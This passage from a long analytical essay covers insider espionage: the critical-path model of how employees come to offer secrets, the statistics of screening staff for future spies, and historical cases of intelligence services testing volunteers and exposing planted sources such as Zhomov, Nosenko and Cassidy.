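More than one spy may also be responsible for the same damage. In June 1985 Ames named Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers who were working for the FBI. Hanssen gave the KGB the same names in October. The Soviets executed both men, and one can reasonably attribute their deaths to Ames, to Hanssen or to both. Any total for volunteers should count each death only once.

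A fair test would then need a damage rating for every known spy, including the obscure ones, and the public databases don't have one. Herbig records who succeeded in passing information and for how long, but not how much harm it did. Taylor and Snow collected 40 variables on each of their cases, but the seven they published do not include damage. Government assessments could fill the gap, but most are secret. For example, the inspector general's full report on Hanssen is 674 pages long, and the public has only a 31-page summary.

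Uncaught spies could also change the answer. If they are more often recruits, as the Cuban cases suggest, counting them would tend to raise the recruits' share of the damage. But a single uncaught volunteer with access like Hanssen's could have done more damage than several uncaught recruits.

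## How an insider comes to offer secrets

John Walker was short of money when he went to the Soviet Embassy, but so were many sailors who never sold secrets. The critical-path model is one influential attempt to explain such differences. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes a hostile act by an insider as the end of a process that builds over time. An employee arrives with certain predispositions, comes under stress and starts to behave in ways that worry other people. The organization responds badly or not at all, and the employee acts.

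The model covers leakers, saboteurs and employees who attack their colleagues as well as spies. Shaw and Sellers say that the risk grows as the factors accumulate, roughly in the order given. Very few employees show all of them, and a good manager or a change in circumstances can keep even those few from acting.

### The stages of the path

The predispositions include psychiatric and medical problems, trouble getting along with people or following rules, earlier offences, ties to hostile or criminal groups, and travel that could have brought someone into contact with such groups. Walker, for example, was arrested for burglarizing a gas station in 1955, and a judge let him choose between jail and the armed forces. Robert Hanssen said that police corruption in two generations of his family had "really lowered the bar" for him.

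One predisposition to spying is a drinking problem. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had drinking problems. However, nine of the 24 said they drank more while spying, so the double life may have caused some of the drinking.

Stressors are personal, professional or financial events that force someone to adjust, including welcome changes. In another set of cases, 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over protected information. These percentages are less informative than they look, because a poor performance review, a stressful office or a quarrel with a colleague was enough to count, and most people who have held a job for a few years could report one of these.

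Concerning behaviour means conduct that managers and colleagues could have noticed. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel, threatened to sue his supervisor and falsely claimed to have been kidnapped and tortured. Hanssen broke into his supervisor's computer. In a study of insiders who misused their organizations' computer systems, 80% had already come to official attention, though the reason could be as minor as lateness.

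Organizations often fail to respond to warning signs because no single person knows enough. Privacy rules and separate offices keep information scattered, and colleagues hesitate to damage someone's career. The Army had unusually clear warnings about Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified documents in 2010. It ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice not to deploy her. After a violent episode and a demotion, the Army took away her weapon but not her access to classified information.

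A harsh response can also make matters worse. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications and hacked the company several years later. He said that security staff had humiliated him. Dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the attacks in one study of sabotage against critical computer systems. Dismissal may have provoked some of them, but employees who have already caused trouble are also the most likely to be dismissed, so the figure does not show how many attacks a gentler exit would have prevented.

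Finally, the insider prepares and acts. Manning offered her material to two news organizations and discussed her plans with hackers. In most cases where insiders attacked the computer systems of financial firms, nobody else appears to have known beforehand. The planning was noticeable in 37% of cases, and in 31% somebody else, most often a colleague, had specific information about it.

### Crises and triggers

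The stages describe how risk builds up but not why a person acts on a particular day. A crisis, which may last for years, is different from a trigger, the event that finally moves someone to act. Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee, described a long crisis. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors found that his wife had cancer. She died after three years, during which he did most of his spying. Hanssen approached a Russian officer in 1993, the day after his own father died, which looks more like the effect of a trigger.

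The psychologist Ursula Wilder argues in *The Psychology of Espionage* (2017) that three things lead a person into espionage: a dysfunctional personality, an acute personal crisis and an easy opportunity. She treats the crisis as central. People with difficult personalities lose more jobs and relationships, and the resulting distress makes their worst traits more pronounced just when they most need to be steady. Spying can then look like a sensible solution to a problem, or the only way out. Wilder limits this account to spies who act mainly out of self-interest.

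Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who spied for Russia, shows how these factors can combine. Shaw and Sellers list him among the spies motivated partly by financial stress. The arrest of Aldrich Ames in 1994 was a warning to nearly everyone else at the CIA, but according to Wilder, it prompted Nicholson to start spying himself and to "do better" at not getting caught.

A crisis may also be invisible from outside. The psychiatrist David Charney, whose view Irvin summarizes, thinks the core of insider spying is a person's private belief that he has failed in his work, finances, family or morals. Two people can suffer the same setback, and only one may see it as a failure. If Charney is right, a list of outward events such as divorces and debts will miss part of what leads people to spy.

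Wilder uses "opportunity" to mean access both to secrets and to an interested customer. A recruiter supplies the customer and may deliberately worsen a target's crisis. A volunteer has to find the customer alone, so trouble at home or at work does not fully explain his offer. He must also think of a foreign government as somewhere to turn.

Herbig discusses both crises and triggers in an appendix on what insider-threat research can add to the study of espionage. Open-source counts, such as those from her database of 209 offenders, probably understate both, because the press and the courts record bankruptcies much better than private quarrels. Her data on motives are easier to use. Money was a motive for 41% of offenders who began before 1980 and 45% of those who began in the 1980s, but only 28% of those who began later. Divided loyalties came second in the latest group, at 22%, and 68% of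 that group received no payment. A model centred on debts and troubled careers may therefore fit recent cases less well than it fits Ames.

### A volunteer in 2025

Nathan Laatsch was a 28-year-old computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), in the division that looks for insider threats. He had a degree in cyber security and had joined the agency in 2019. According to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, he emailed a foreign government to offer classified documents, calling the recent actions of the Trump administration "extremely disturbing". He wrote that he wanted to support "the values that the United States at one time stood for". He attached photographs of two government identity cards with his name and face blacked out.

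The foreign government, which ClearanceJobs identifies as Germany, citing a Washington Post report, alerted the United States. The FBI identified Laatsch from details he had left visible on one of the cards. An undercover agent then wrote to him, posing as the foreign government's representative. Laatsch copied documents by hand, spending 40 to 60 minutes on many of them, and carried the notes out in his socks and lunch box. On 1 May 2025 he left a thumb drive with nine documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia.

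A week later he asked for citizenship in return, because he did not expect things in the United States to improve in the long term (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information to foreign government*, 2025). He said he did not need money. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, after he had sent more than 20 further documents from a laptop at a picnic table. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026, and a judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027. The maximum is life in prison, but the plea agreement recommends 11 to 18 years (SC Media, *Former DIA IT specialist pleads guilty to attempting to leak classified information*).

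The case fits the critical path poorly. None of these accounts mentions drinking, debts, earlier offences or suspicious contacts. Prosecutors had little reason to publish such things, so Laatsch may have had predispositions that are not publicly known. The stressor was political, while the 2015 version of the model lists only personal, professional and financial ones. The actions of a new administration seem to have been a clear trigger, but there is no sign of a long crisis before them.

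DIA cameras recorded Laatsch writing notes at his desk and stuffing them into his socks. By then he had made his offer and the FBI was writing to him, so the note-taking was part of the hostile act rather than a warning of it. There is no public sign that the agency had any earlier warning. Laatsch told the undercover agent that his colleagues could not easily open a case on him, because they would have to change his computer permissions and he would notice.

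Later versions of the model do better. In an overview of its development, Shaw adds stressors that affect whole organizations, such as changes of leadership, or whole communities, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. He also adds "social identity stress", which arises when an employee's values conflict with those of the organization. This describes Laatsch well, but it would also describe many other federal employees in 2025 who disliked the new administration and kept its secrets. These additions let the model explain more spies after the fact, but do little to distinguish spies from their colleagues.

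### Objections and replies

Researchers built the model from people who had already done something hostile. Spies have many things in common that they also share with everyone else, so to show that a factor matters, researchers would have to find it more often in spies than in comparable employees who stayed loyal. Hindsight is also a problem, because an investigator who knows how a case ended will look for warning signs and find them. For example, Shaw and Sellers list among Ana Montes's concerning behaviours that she alienated colleagues and reportedly left an urgent meeting at the Pentagon during a crisis. Yet Shaw and the psychologist Mark Lenzenweger, who has since worked with him on the model, have named her as the kind of quiet insider it would miss.

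The cases also consist almost entirely of people who got caught. Much of Wilder's psychological evidence comes from Project Slammer, for which American intelligence researchers interviewed more than 40 spies in prison. If heavy drinkers and people who quarrel with their supervisors are easier to catch, researchers who study prisoners will overestimate how common these problems are among spies. The bias may be especially strong for volunteers, because so many of them failed at their first attempt.

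Shaw and Lenzenweger accept both points. In a pilot study, they found that the model's average score was 14.8 for employees believed to be trustworthy, 27.0 for employees referred for investigation, and 51.7 for known offenders. The model needs this sort of comparison, and the differences are large, but averages do not show how much the groups overlap, which determines how many innocent people a screen would flag. The file on a known offender is also likely to be much thicker than the file on an ordinary employee, so a scorer has more chances to find something that raises the score. A fairer test would score employees and wait to see who offended, but so few do that it would need an enormous number of people or a great deal of time.

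Shaw also cites research on how employees write. People with signs of insider risk expressed anger, blame and victimhood much more than their peers did, which distinguished them from people who were merely unhappy at work. This research did have a comparison group, but most of the signs of insider risk fall short of betrayal.

In a rival account, the Multiple Approach Pathway to Insider Threat (MAP-IT), ordinary social processes can lead people to commit hostile insider acts even when nothing is wrong with them. Shaw and Sellers, by contrast, write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". According to MAP-IT, most people belong to several groups at once, such as a family, a profession and a country, and want to think well of themselves. When the demands of two groups conflict, they look for a way to justify favouring one. If they come to feel that their employer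 has broken its side of the bargain, betraying it may seem fair.

MAP-IT has three paths to insider harm. Some insiders do harm unintentionally, for example by ignoring a security rule to save time. Others are ambivalent, and may leak something small while remaining attached to the organization. A few intend the harm, whether to benefit themselves, to hurt somebody, or to help people outside the organization. People can move between paths. Laatsch would probably count as someone who meant to help outsiders, although his request for citizenship shows he also wanted something for himself.

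The developers of the critical-path model reply that it already allows for different routes to the same act, and that they have rarely found insiders with ideological or financial motives who had not also become disgruntled at work. That would be a strong answer if they had measured disgruntlement before the act, without knowing how each person would later behave. But they mostly reconstructed it afterwards, so the objections above apply. MAP-IT, which is based on cases and findings from workplace psychology, has not passed a predictive test either. However, it requires fewer assumptions about unreported facts to explain a volunteer like Laatsch.

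Other refinements have made the model easier to use but have not shown whether it predicts anything. Pathfinder, a computer application based on the model, takes about two hours to score a new case. Lenzenweger and Shaw then produced a shorter index that takes about 20 minutes and gives similar results. That makes the index a good substitute for Pathfinder, but both could be wrong about the same people. The scoring mostly adds up the factors with equal weights, and the developers do not know whether risk accumulates this way or jumps once it passes a threshold. Shaw also warns managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a risk.

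### Screening a million people

Even an accurate screen would mostly flag the wrong people, because volunteers are so rare. Suppose ten of an organization's one million cleared staff will volunteer to spy. A screen that flags 80% of the future volunteers and only 2% of everyone else would flag eight volunteers and about 20,000 other people. No published evidence suggests that a real screen for spies performs this well.

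| | Will volunteer | Will not volunteer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 20,000 | 20,008 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 979,990 | 979,992 |
| All staff | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 2,500 flagged employees is a future volunteer. The screen is still informative, because that is forty times the rate among all employees, which is one in 100,000. But the organization would have to investigate 20,008 people to find eight future volunteers, and it would still miss two.

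Ten in a million is also a generous assumption for a single year, since the known American cases from the 1990s came to less than half a volunteer per million clearances. Wilder makes the same point by comparing the 20 arrests in 1984 and 1985 combined, which were record years, with the 1,220,678 top secret clearances active in 2015. With half a volunteer per million staff, one flag in 50,000 would be correct. A smaller employer would have fewer false alarms but also fewer volunteers to find. At the original rate of ten in a million, an AI laboratory with 5,000 employees would wrongly flag about 100 of them, and only one such laboratory in 20 would have a volunteer.

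The false alarms could also do harm. Shaw and Sellers warn that aggressive investigations can push an employee towards a hostile act. If the investigations drove one in 2,000 of the wrongly flagged people to a hostile act, the screen would create ten hostile insiders, more than the eight it would find.

A second check on everyone flagged would help. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about six volunteers and 400 other people would remain, so one in 64 would be a volunteer. But the mistakes would probably be related, because an employee who drinks, quarrels with his supervisor and is going through a divorce will look worrying on almost any test, whether or not he would approach a foreign embassy.

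The same screen is far more useful when investigators already have a reason to suspect a small group. Suppose they know that one of the 100 people with access to a document leaked it. The screen would flag about two of the innocent people and have an 80% chance of flagging the leaker, so each flagged person would have a 29% chance of being the leaker. That is too low to justify an arrest, but investigators could start with the people flagged. Shaw and Sellers mainly recommend using the screen this way, to assess employees who have already come to the attention of security staff and to decide which cases deserve the most effort. They admit that the ability to predict who will commit a harmful act is "not well established".

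The model can also guide support for employees without anyone having to identify a future spy. ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, advises that early intervention in a personal crisis could save someone from "the worst decision of their life". Help with debt or bereavement also benefits the thousands of people who would never have betrayed anyone, so a mistaken offer of help does much less damage than a mistaken investigation. Nobody has shown how many cases of espionage such help prevents, and it would probably have made no difference to Laatsch, whose complaint was about the government.

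Shaw and Sellers suggest that case officers could also use the scores to judge whether a foreign official is open to recruitment. A high score could mean either that the official would accept an offer or that he would be too unstable to handle. The model does not yet distinguish people who volunteer from people who wait for an approach, although its developers hope to add this distinction.

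## How services test volunteers and expose planted ones

When a stranger offers secrets, an intelligence service needs to know who he is, whether he can get what he promises, why he is offering it, and whether an opposing service is directing him. Officers call the evidence on these points his bona fides. The last question is the hardest to settle, because a planted volunteer, or "dangle", has to lie only about whom he is working for and why he came. If the opposing service sends a real engineer under his own name, for example, checks will confirm his identity, and he will answer technical questions well because he knows the work.

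| Evidence | What it can show | How a planted volunteer can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity papers, directories, files | He exists and holds the job he claims | He uses his real name and job |
| Questions about his work | He knows what someone in that job would know | He really does the job |
| Sample documents | He has access to secrets | The opposing service gives him genuine ones |
| His account of his motives | He has a believable reason to take the risk | He rehearses a story, or has real debts |
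| A watch on the meeting place | Whether security officers are waiting there | The opposing service stays away |
| A polygraph test | Whether he reacts as liars are supposed to | He prepares, or stays calm |
| Comparison with other sources | Whether his information is true | He supplies true information |
| A defector or agent from the opposing service | Whether that service controls him | The opposing service has to deceive or plant that person too |

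*Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025), a study of one source planted by the Soviets, lists six traditional methods of validating a source. A service can compare his reports with those from other sources, set him specific tasks, collect information about him, give him a polygraph test, put him under surveillance, and look for somebody inside the opposing service who knows about him. Officers should, according to Orleans, consider all six and keep revalidating the source, since the opponent may catch and turn one who was genuine at first. No method is conclusive alone. Aldrich Ames, for example, passed a polygraph test while he was spying for the KGB.

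### The end of the brush-off

Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, once avoided planted volunteers by refusing nearly everyone. Serov complained in his 1962 lecture that most officers had assumed every offer was a provocation, turned it down, and told Moscow only afterwards, when it was too late to correct a mistake. This protected the officers from traps, but the GRU also lost any genuine volunteers. In the two years before the lecture, headquarters had intervened, and officers had begun to consider offers more carefully.

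One of Serov's examples is from Stockholm in May 1959, when two men told the Soviet military attaché that they had served in the army and could supply information about the naval base for a reward. He broke off the conversation and reported them to the Swedish defence ministry a few days later. The police took almost a year to identify the men, whose arrest made headlines in March 1960. At their trial they said they had only wanted to trick the embassy out of 2,000 kronor. Serov thought the attaché had probably discouraged other people from volunteering. He could be right even if the men were swindlers, because anyone thinking of approaching the embassy could read in the newspapers what had happened to them.

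A service can test a volunteer without turning him away by watching the place where he proposes to meet. In Rome, an Italian telephoned the Soviet embassy and asked an officer to meet him in town, at a time and place he had picked. The GRU's local chief sent nobody to the meeting but had the area watched, and the watchers found Italian counterintelligence officers all around it. If the caller had been genuine, he would have lost only an evening. The GRU tested D, the gambler with the Top Secret documents, in the same way. Watchers saw him arrive with a bundle and noticed nothing suspicious.

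Officers then asked D to bring the documents to an official Soviet building, which was riskier. This made it harder for counterintelligence to stage an incident, but Serov objected that the security service was probably already watching a man with D's job and habits. Such a test can therefore expose a genuine volunteer. When officers asked another man, X, to make a second visit to check his honesty, he refused to take the risk again, and they counted his caution in his favour.

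Serov told his officers to find out first what a visitor could supply, and to ask about his identity later and tactfully. He said a real volunteer usually tries to hide who he is, while a plant boasts about his position. A West German who gave his name as Konrad Loezel claimed to run a travel bureau, sit on a defence committee of the Bavarian parliament, know about all the military construction in Bavaria and have a confederate in a fighter squadron. He grew confused when officers pressed him for details. By contrast, a 22-year-old Scandinavian withheld his surname at first and admitted when he could not answer a question. The officers believed him, though headquarters decided he had too little access to be worth keeping.

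These signs work only while the other side doesn't know about them. The CIA obtained the lecture and circulated a version of it, marked Secret, to its own officers. Anyone preparing a plant could have learned from it to send a modest man who was slow to give his name.

The GRU often never found out whether it had judged correctly. In October 1956 an officer at one Soviet mission found a locker key in the mailbox. A caller later said the locker was at the bus station, but counterintelligence cars were nearby, so the Soviets left the locker alone. Serov thought the caller could have been either a real walk-in or a plant. A CIA note on the lecture describes what appears to be the same episode in Washington. The locker held wiring diagrams for an electronic device. The most likely suspect was a mentally ill man who had once worked for an industrial company, which would mean both of Serov's guesses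 were wrong.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose 100 people walk in. Ten are genuine and useful, 15 are plants, and 75 are worthless (swindlers, cranks or people with nothing to offer). A test passes 80% of the genuine volunteers, 20% of the plants and 5% of the worthless. These numbers are invented, though Serov said that most of the people who regularly turned up at Soviet embassies had nothing of value.

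| | Genuine | Planted | Worthless | Total | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in | 10 | 15 | 75 | 100 | 10% |
| Pass one test | 8 | 3 | 3.75 | 14.75 | 54% |
| Pass a second, independent test | 6.4 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 7.19 | 89% |

The first test helps a lot, but nearly half of the people who pass it are not genuine. After a second test with the same pass rates, about 89% of those left are genuine, but the two tests together have turned away 3.6 of the ten genuine volunteers.

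As with the screening of employees, the second test is this useful only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. That is plausible for swindlers, who may get through one interview by luck, but much less plausible for plants, because a competent service prepares them for the whole examination.

Suppose instead that three of the 15 plants are good enough to pass any test and the other 12 always fail. The first test produces the same numbers as before, so the service cannot tell the two cases apart. But the second test removes none of the three good plants, and only 67% of the people who pass it are genuine. A third test lowers that share to 63%, because it rejects another fifth of the genuine volunteers and none of the plants.

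An opponent who knows the tests can get even more plants through. If 90% of plants pass, compared with 80% of genuine volunteers, then only 32% of those who pass one test are genuine. A pass still makes it unlikely that the visitor is a crank, but the number of plants per genuine volunteer rises from 1.5 to 1.7. So the service needs evidence its opponent could not have prepared.

### A plant who passed

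Aleksandr Zhomov's case shows how a service can prepare several kinds of evidence at once. He was a KGB counterintelligence officer who ran the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. According to Orleans, he approached Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief, on the overnight train to Leningrad in May 1987 and handed him an offer to spy, along with recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. Zhomov wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing and that he wanted to leave for America.

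The KGB had sent Zhomov to protect Ames. The CIA was trying to understand why it had lost so many Soviet sources in 1985 and 1986, and Zhomov gave it an accurate list of the people the KGB had arrested. He attributed the arrests to superb Soviet surveillance and careless American methods.

Zhomov also warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers to the Moscow station. They began arriving in July and matched his descriptions. The KGB had written the warning and sent the volunteers, so the match only looked like independent confirmation. The CIA accepted the false volunteers because rejecting them might have drawn suspicion to Zhomov, and handling them took up most of the station's time.

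He also benefited from a CIA rule of thumb. In 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA officer, reviewed earlier cases and found none in which the KGB had used a staff officer as a plant, apparently because it feared that the officer would really defect. Many people in the CIA's Soviet division came to believe that it never would. Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about this belief. In his first sale, Ames had also named suspected double agents, which showed the KGB which of its earlier plants had failed. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer (1981) argues in *Strategic Deception, Counterdeception* that deception is more likely to succeed when the deceiver knows how the target thinks.

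Other services studied the CIA's tests. Havanna-Berlin Connection (2026), a blog that cites a file from the archive of the East German security service, describes a request from a Cuban official, Pérez Cernada. He asked how the CIA vetted agents from socialist countries, with examples from closed cases, and how to train double agents to pass.

Zhomov's arrangements for contact prevented the CIA from questioning him at length. He left documents in Downing's briefcase, in an unlocked car, on Friday evenings he chose. He answered written test questions vaguely or said he was saving his best information until he was safely out of the country. Some managers did not want to press him in case he became angry.

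Two later pieces of evidence were harder for the KGB to control. In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former KGB officer, defected in New Jersey. He recognized Zhomov's photograph and said Zhomov was happily married, which contradicted part of Zhomov's stated motive. By April 1990 the five people at CIA headquarters who knew about the case were taking informal votes after each exchange, and a majority judged Zhomov genuine in only about half of them. The CIA then offered to smuggle Zhomov out, and gave him an altered American passport and a route through Estonia to Helsinki.

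A real defector had good reason to leave, and the KGB could not let a plant leave without risking that he would stay in the West. Zhomov never arrived. A man who may have been Zhomov passed an angry note on the train, saying the identity was too dangerous to use. The CIA concluded that the KGB had controlled him throughout. The test worked, but it also revealed an escape route to the KGB and gave it an example of a CIA passport.

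### Turning away a genuine volunteer

How much doubt a service should accept depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. In the first example, eight genuine volunteers and three plants passed the test. If worthless visitors only waste time, accepting everyone who passes is worthwhile as long as the harm from one plant is less than about 2.7 times the benefit from one genuine volunteer. If the opponent can get 90% of its plants through the test, that limit drops to about 0.6 times.

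Tolkachev, the engineer who spied for the CIA in Moscow, came close to giving up. According to Royden, headquarters kept refusing him partly because his first note, in January 1977, contained neither his name nor any sign that he knew secrets. Falling into a trap would also have been especially damaging then, because the CIA had other operations planned in Moscow and the incoming secretary of state was about to visit. After Tolkachev's third approach, his persistence impressed the station chief, but headquarters still forbade a reply.

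In December 1977 Tolkachev supplied two typed pages on the electronic systems of a Soviet aircraft. Evaluators thought the information very interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, which seems to have been the standard that headquarters required. That standard has some logic because the KGB would not willingly give away something that hurt it badly, but a sensible volunteer will also keep his most damaging secrets out of a note to a stranger. In February 1978 Tolkachev described the problem as a "vicious circle" in which he was afraid to write much about himself and the Americans were afraid to contact him without that information.

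That month the Pentagon happened to tell the CIA how much it wanted information on Soviet aircraft electronics, and headquarters finally agreed to respond. On 1 March, before anyone had managed to reach him, Tolkachev handed over 11 more pages that included his name and address, and said he would stop trying if he got no answer. A CIA officer spoke to him by phone four days later.

Even then, the CIA could test him without trusting him completely. It left instructions for him in a construction worker's mitten and asked him to send letters in secret writing, which was less risky than meeting him. Their contents convinced senior managers that he was genuine. An officer met him on New Year's Day 1979, almost two years after his first approach, and the American military later found that his reports matched its photographs and intercepted communications.

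Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel, also had trouble reaching Western intelligence in 1960. He gave letters to two American students, a British businessman and a Canadian businessman over several months before he succeeded. Ivan Serov, the head of the GRU, lost his job after the Soviets discovered that Penkovsky was spying for the Americans and the British.

If one service refuses a volunteer, another may accept him. Fritz Kolbe, an official in the German foreign ministry, took documents to Bern in 1943, and by most accounts the British there turned him away. A CIA bibliography describes him as an idealistic walk-in who then gave valuable German papers to the OSS station under Allen Dulles. In 1992 the Americans reportedly showed little interest in Vasili Mitrokhin, a retired KGB archivist who had secretly copied files for years. He went to the British, who brought him and his notes to Britain.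 Both times, the West got the material only because the volunteer tried again and an ally was willing to listen.

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, contacted the CIA in Geneva in 1962. CIA officers soon decided that the KGB had sent him to distract them from the leads of an earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn. Nosenko returned in January 1964, two months after President Kennedy's assassination. This time he wanted to defect, and he said he had handled the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald. In April 1964 the CIA locked him up and began hostile interrogation, and it held him for more than three years. Heuer later reviewed the records for a secret CIA article, which Clark transcribes in *The Fallacies of Howard J. Osborn and Richards J. Heuer, et al*.

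By Heuer's account, the interrogators were trying to prove Nosenko's guilt. They used the polygraph to pressure him, which ruined it as a test, and largely ignored the information he offered. In 1967 the deputy chief of the Soviet division, Tennent Bagley, submitted an 835-page report listing hundreds of gaps and discrepancies in Nosenko's story. A security officer, Bruce Solie, then questioned Nosenko in a friendly way for nine months and concluded that he was genuine. Three officers reviewed the evidence afterwards. They found 14 discrepancies that at least one of them thought important, and voted two to one in his favour. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, had given Bagley a medal for exposing Nosenko as a plant. About four years later he gave Solie one for rehabilitating him.

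Heuer found five approaches in the arguments about Nosenko. Analysts can ask whether the opponent had a motive to deceive, look for anomalies in the source's story, or compare it with what a trusted source has said. They can also estimate how much the opponent lost by giving up the information, or make predictions that would fail if the source were a plant. Bagley relied heavily on anomalies, while Nosenko's defenders argued that the KGB would never have given away so much. Each method has a weakness. Honest people forget and exaggerate, so their stories contain anomalies too. A large loss to the opponent is good evidence that a source is genuine, but a small one does not show that he is a plant.

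CIA officers who thought Nosenko was a plant also began to doubt anyone who supported him, and about a dozen other sources came under suspicion. They decided that the KGB must have a highly placed agent in the CIA, and the search for this agent damaged the careers of several innocent officers. Critics called this theory the "Monster Plot", and a declassified CIA study found that it made new sources harder to develop and led officers to doubt information they could have confirmed.

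James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief and the theory's main defender, left in 1974, and the agency then became too trusting of its sources. Paul Redmond, a later counterintelligence chief whom Orleans quotes, described officers who refused to believe that their sources could be under hostile control, particularly when promotions depended on those sources. Zhomov approached the CIA while this attitude persisted.

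### Accepting a plant

When Serov gave his lecture, the GRU was itself running Joseph Cassidy, an American army sergeant whom the FBI had planted on it in 1959. In David Wise's account, the FBI arranged for Cassidy to play volleyball with Soviet officials rather than walk into an embassy, and one of the officials recruited him.

The operation lasted 23 years. According to Penguin Random House's description of Wise's *Cassidy's Run*, it lured ten Soviet spies, including a professor at the University of Minnesota. Two FBI agents died in a plane crash while following one of the spies. A planted source exposes anyone who meets him, pays him or collects his documents to the service that planted him.

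To remain believable, Cassidy had to supply secrets. An encyclopedia article, *Operation Shocker*, puts the total at more than 4,000 documents, which mixed real American research on nerve gas with invented research. The Americans believed nobody could make a nerve agent called GJ stable enough for a weapon, and they hoped the Soviets would waste money trying. Wise suggests that the documents may instead have encouraged the Soviet programme that produced the Novichok nerve agents. This is speculation, since Soviet chemists had their own reasons to develop new weapons, but a service that sends true information to an opponent cannot be sure how the opponent will use it.

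The KGB was so wary of releasing real information that it limited its own use of plants. Ames said that Soviet officials would not approve the release of even worthless documents, because they feared somebody might later accuse them of treason. The KGB chose Zhomov's material cleverly. It gave away few live secrets, because it had already arrested the sources on his list and had invented the false volunteers he warned about. To judge what a source's material shows about him, a service should therefore ask how much its release harmed the opponent, which may be much less than it helps the service.

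A plant can tell his own service how the other service communicates, who its officers are and what it wants to know. He can also pass false information, waste the officers' time and collect their money. Orleans writes that Zhomov did all of this, though Orleans is less certain about the money. A plant can also discredit real sources. In 1989 the CIA discarded the reports of Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine Russian volunteer, partly because information from Zhomov suggested that the KGB controlled Fedorenko. Ames was one of the few officers who disagreed.

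Cuba used plants on a larger scale. In July 1987 its state television began a series on the CIA, with film of American diplomats picking up bags and leaving electronic equipment in the woods outside Havana. Ten self-described Cuban agents, including a tuna boat captain, a doctor and a trade official, then told reporters how they had fooled the Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim*. One, Eduardo Leal, said the CIA had awarded him a medal and a diploma. The agents also accused the CIA of spreading diseases in Cuba, but their only support for this was questions their contacts had asked, which is a reason for some caution about their account.

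The ten were a fraction of the total. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012) reports a former CIA analyst's estimate of four dozen Cuban double agents over almost three decades. History News Network's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, which carries a Washington Free Beacon story, reports that Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian (not the Fischer who counted American spies), puts the number of false sources in East Germany, Cuba and the Soviet Union at nearly 100. Fischer thinks the CIA was vulnerable because it recruited so few Soviet sources and had to rely on walk-ins.

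Cuba seems to have revealed its agents because it was about to lose them anyway. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer who knew about the operation, had defected in June. The agents gave reporters several explanations, including their government's fear that the CIA would expose them. As in Zhomov's case, the most useful evidence came from someone who had worked for the opposing service.

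### When the recruited source is hostile

Agents whom a service recruits can also be plants, as one of the Cuban cases suggests. Dulce Maria Santiesteban, one of the ten, said the CIA had recruited her in Spain in 1976, but all ten said they were already working for Cuban intelligence when they first met the CIA. An officer who makes the first approach may feel safer because he picked the target, but the opposing service can put a suitable person where he will look, as the FBI did with Cassidy. The target can also report the approach to the opposing service and then accept it under that service's control.

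The worst modern example is the bombing of a CIA base near Khost, in Afghanistan, on 30 December 2009. Humam al-Balawi was a Jordanian doctor who wrote for jihadist websites. Jordanian intelligence detained him, recruited him and sent him to Pakistan. There he supplied information suggesting that he was close to al-Qaeda's leaders. CIA officers were eager to meet him and let him into the base without searching him. He detonated a suicide vest, killing seven CIA employees and contractors and his Jordanian case officer.

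Balawi had not volunteered, and the Jordanians knew exactly who he was. They were mainly uncertain about whose side he was on. His reports could not settle that question, because al-Qaeda had good reason to help him look valuable. The CIA's inquiry found that a Jordanian officer had expressed suspicions beforehand and that the warning did not reach the people who needed it. Searching every visitor would have made the base safer whether or not its officers trusted him.

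### When the buyer is the impostor

A volunteer also has to test the buyer, but has far fewer ways to do so. In April 2020, Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, mailed restricted documents about submarine reactors to a foreign government, with instructions for a reply. That government, which *The New York Times* later identified as Brazil, gave the package to the FBI in December. An undercover agent wrote back posing as its representative, much as another did with Nathan Laatsch in 2025.

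Toebbe wanted proof that he was dealing with the right country. The FBI arranged a signal at a location in Washington associated with that country, and he accepted it. He probably thought only the real government could have put it there, much as the CIA thought only a genuine source could have predicted the KGB's false volunteers. But a government that had given his letter to the FBI would also have been willing to help with a signal.

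The FBI paid Toebbe in cryptocurrency, and he left memory cards at places its agents had chosen, the first hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich. In October 2021 the FBI arrested him and his wife Diana, who had kept watch for him. A judge sentenced each of them to about 20 years in prison. Toebbe had no files, no surveillance team and no source inside the FBI, so he could judge the buyer only by the buyer's own messages, money and signals.

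## Fabricators, fantasists and self-promoters

A volunteer can mislead an intelligence service without working for another one. Officers use the term "fabricators" for volunteers who invent secrets or access because they want money or asylum. Other volunteers believe a false story, or exaggerate access that is real but minor. All of these people should be easier to catch than planted volunteers, because no opposing service gives them genuine documents or rehearses their answers, but one Iraqi asylum seeker still misled the United States about biological weapons for four years.

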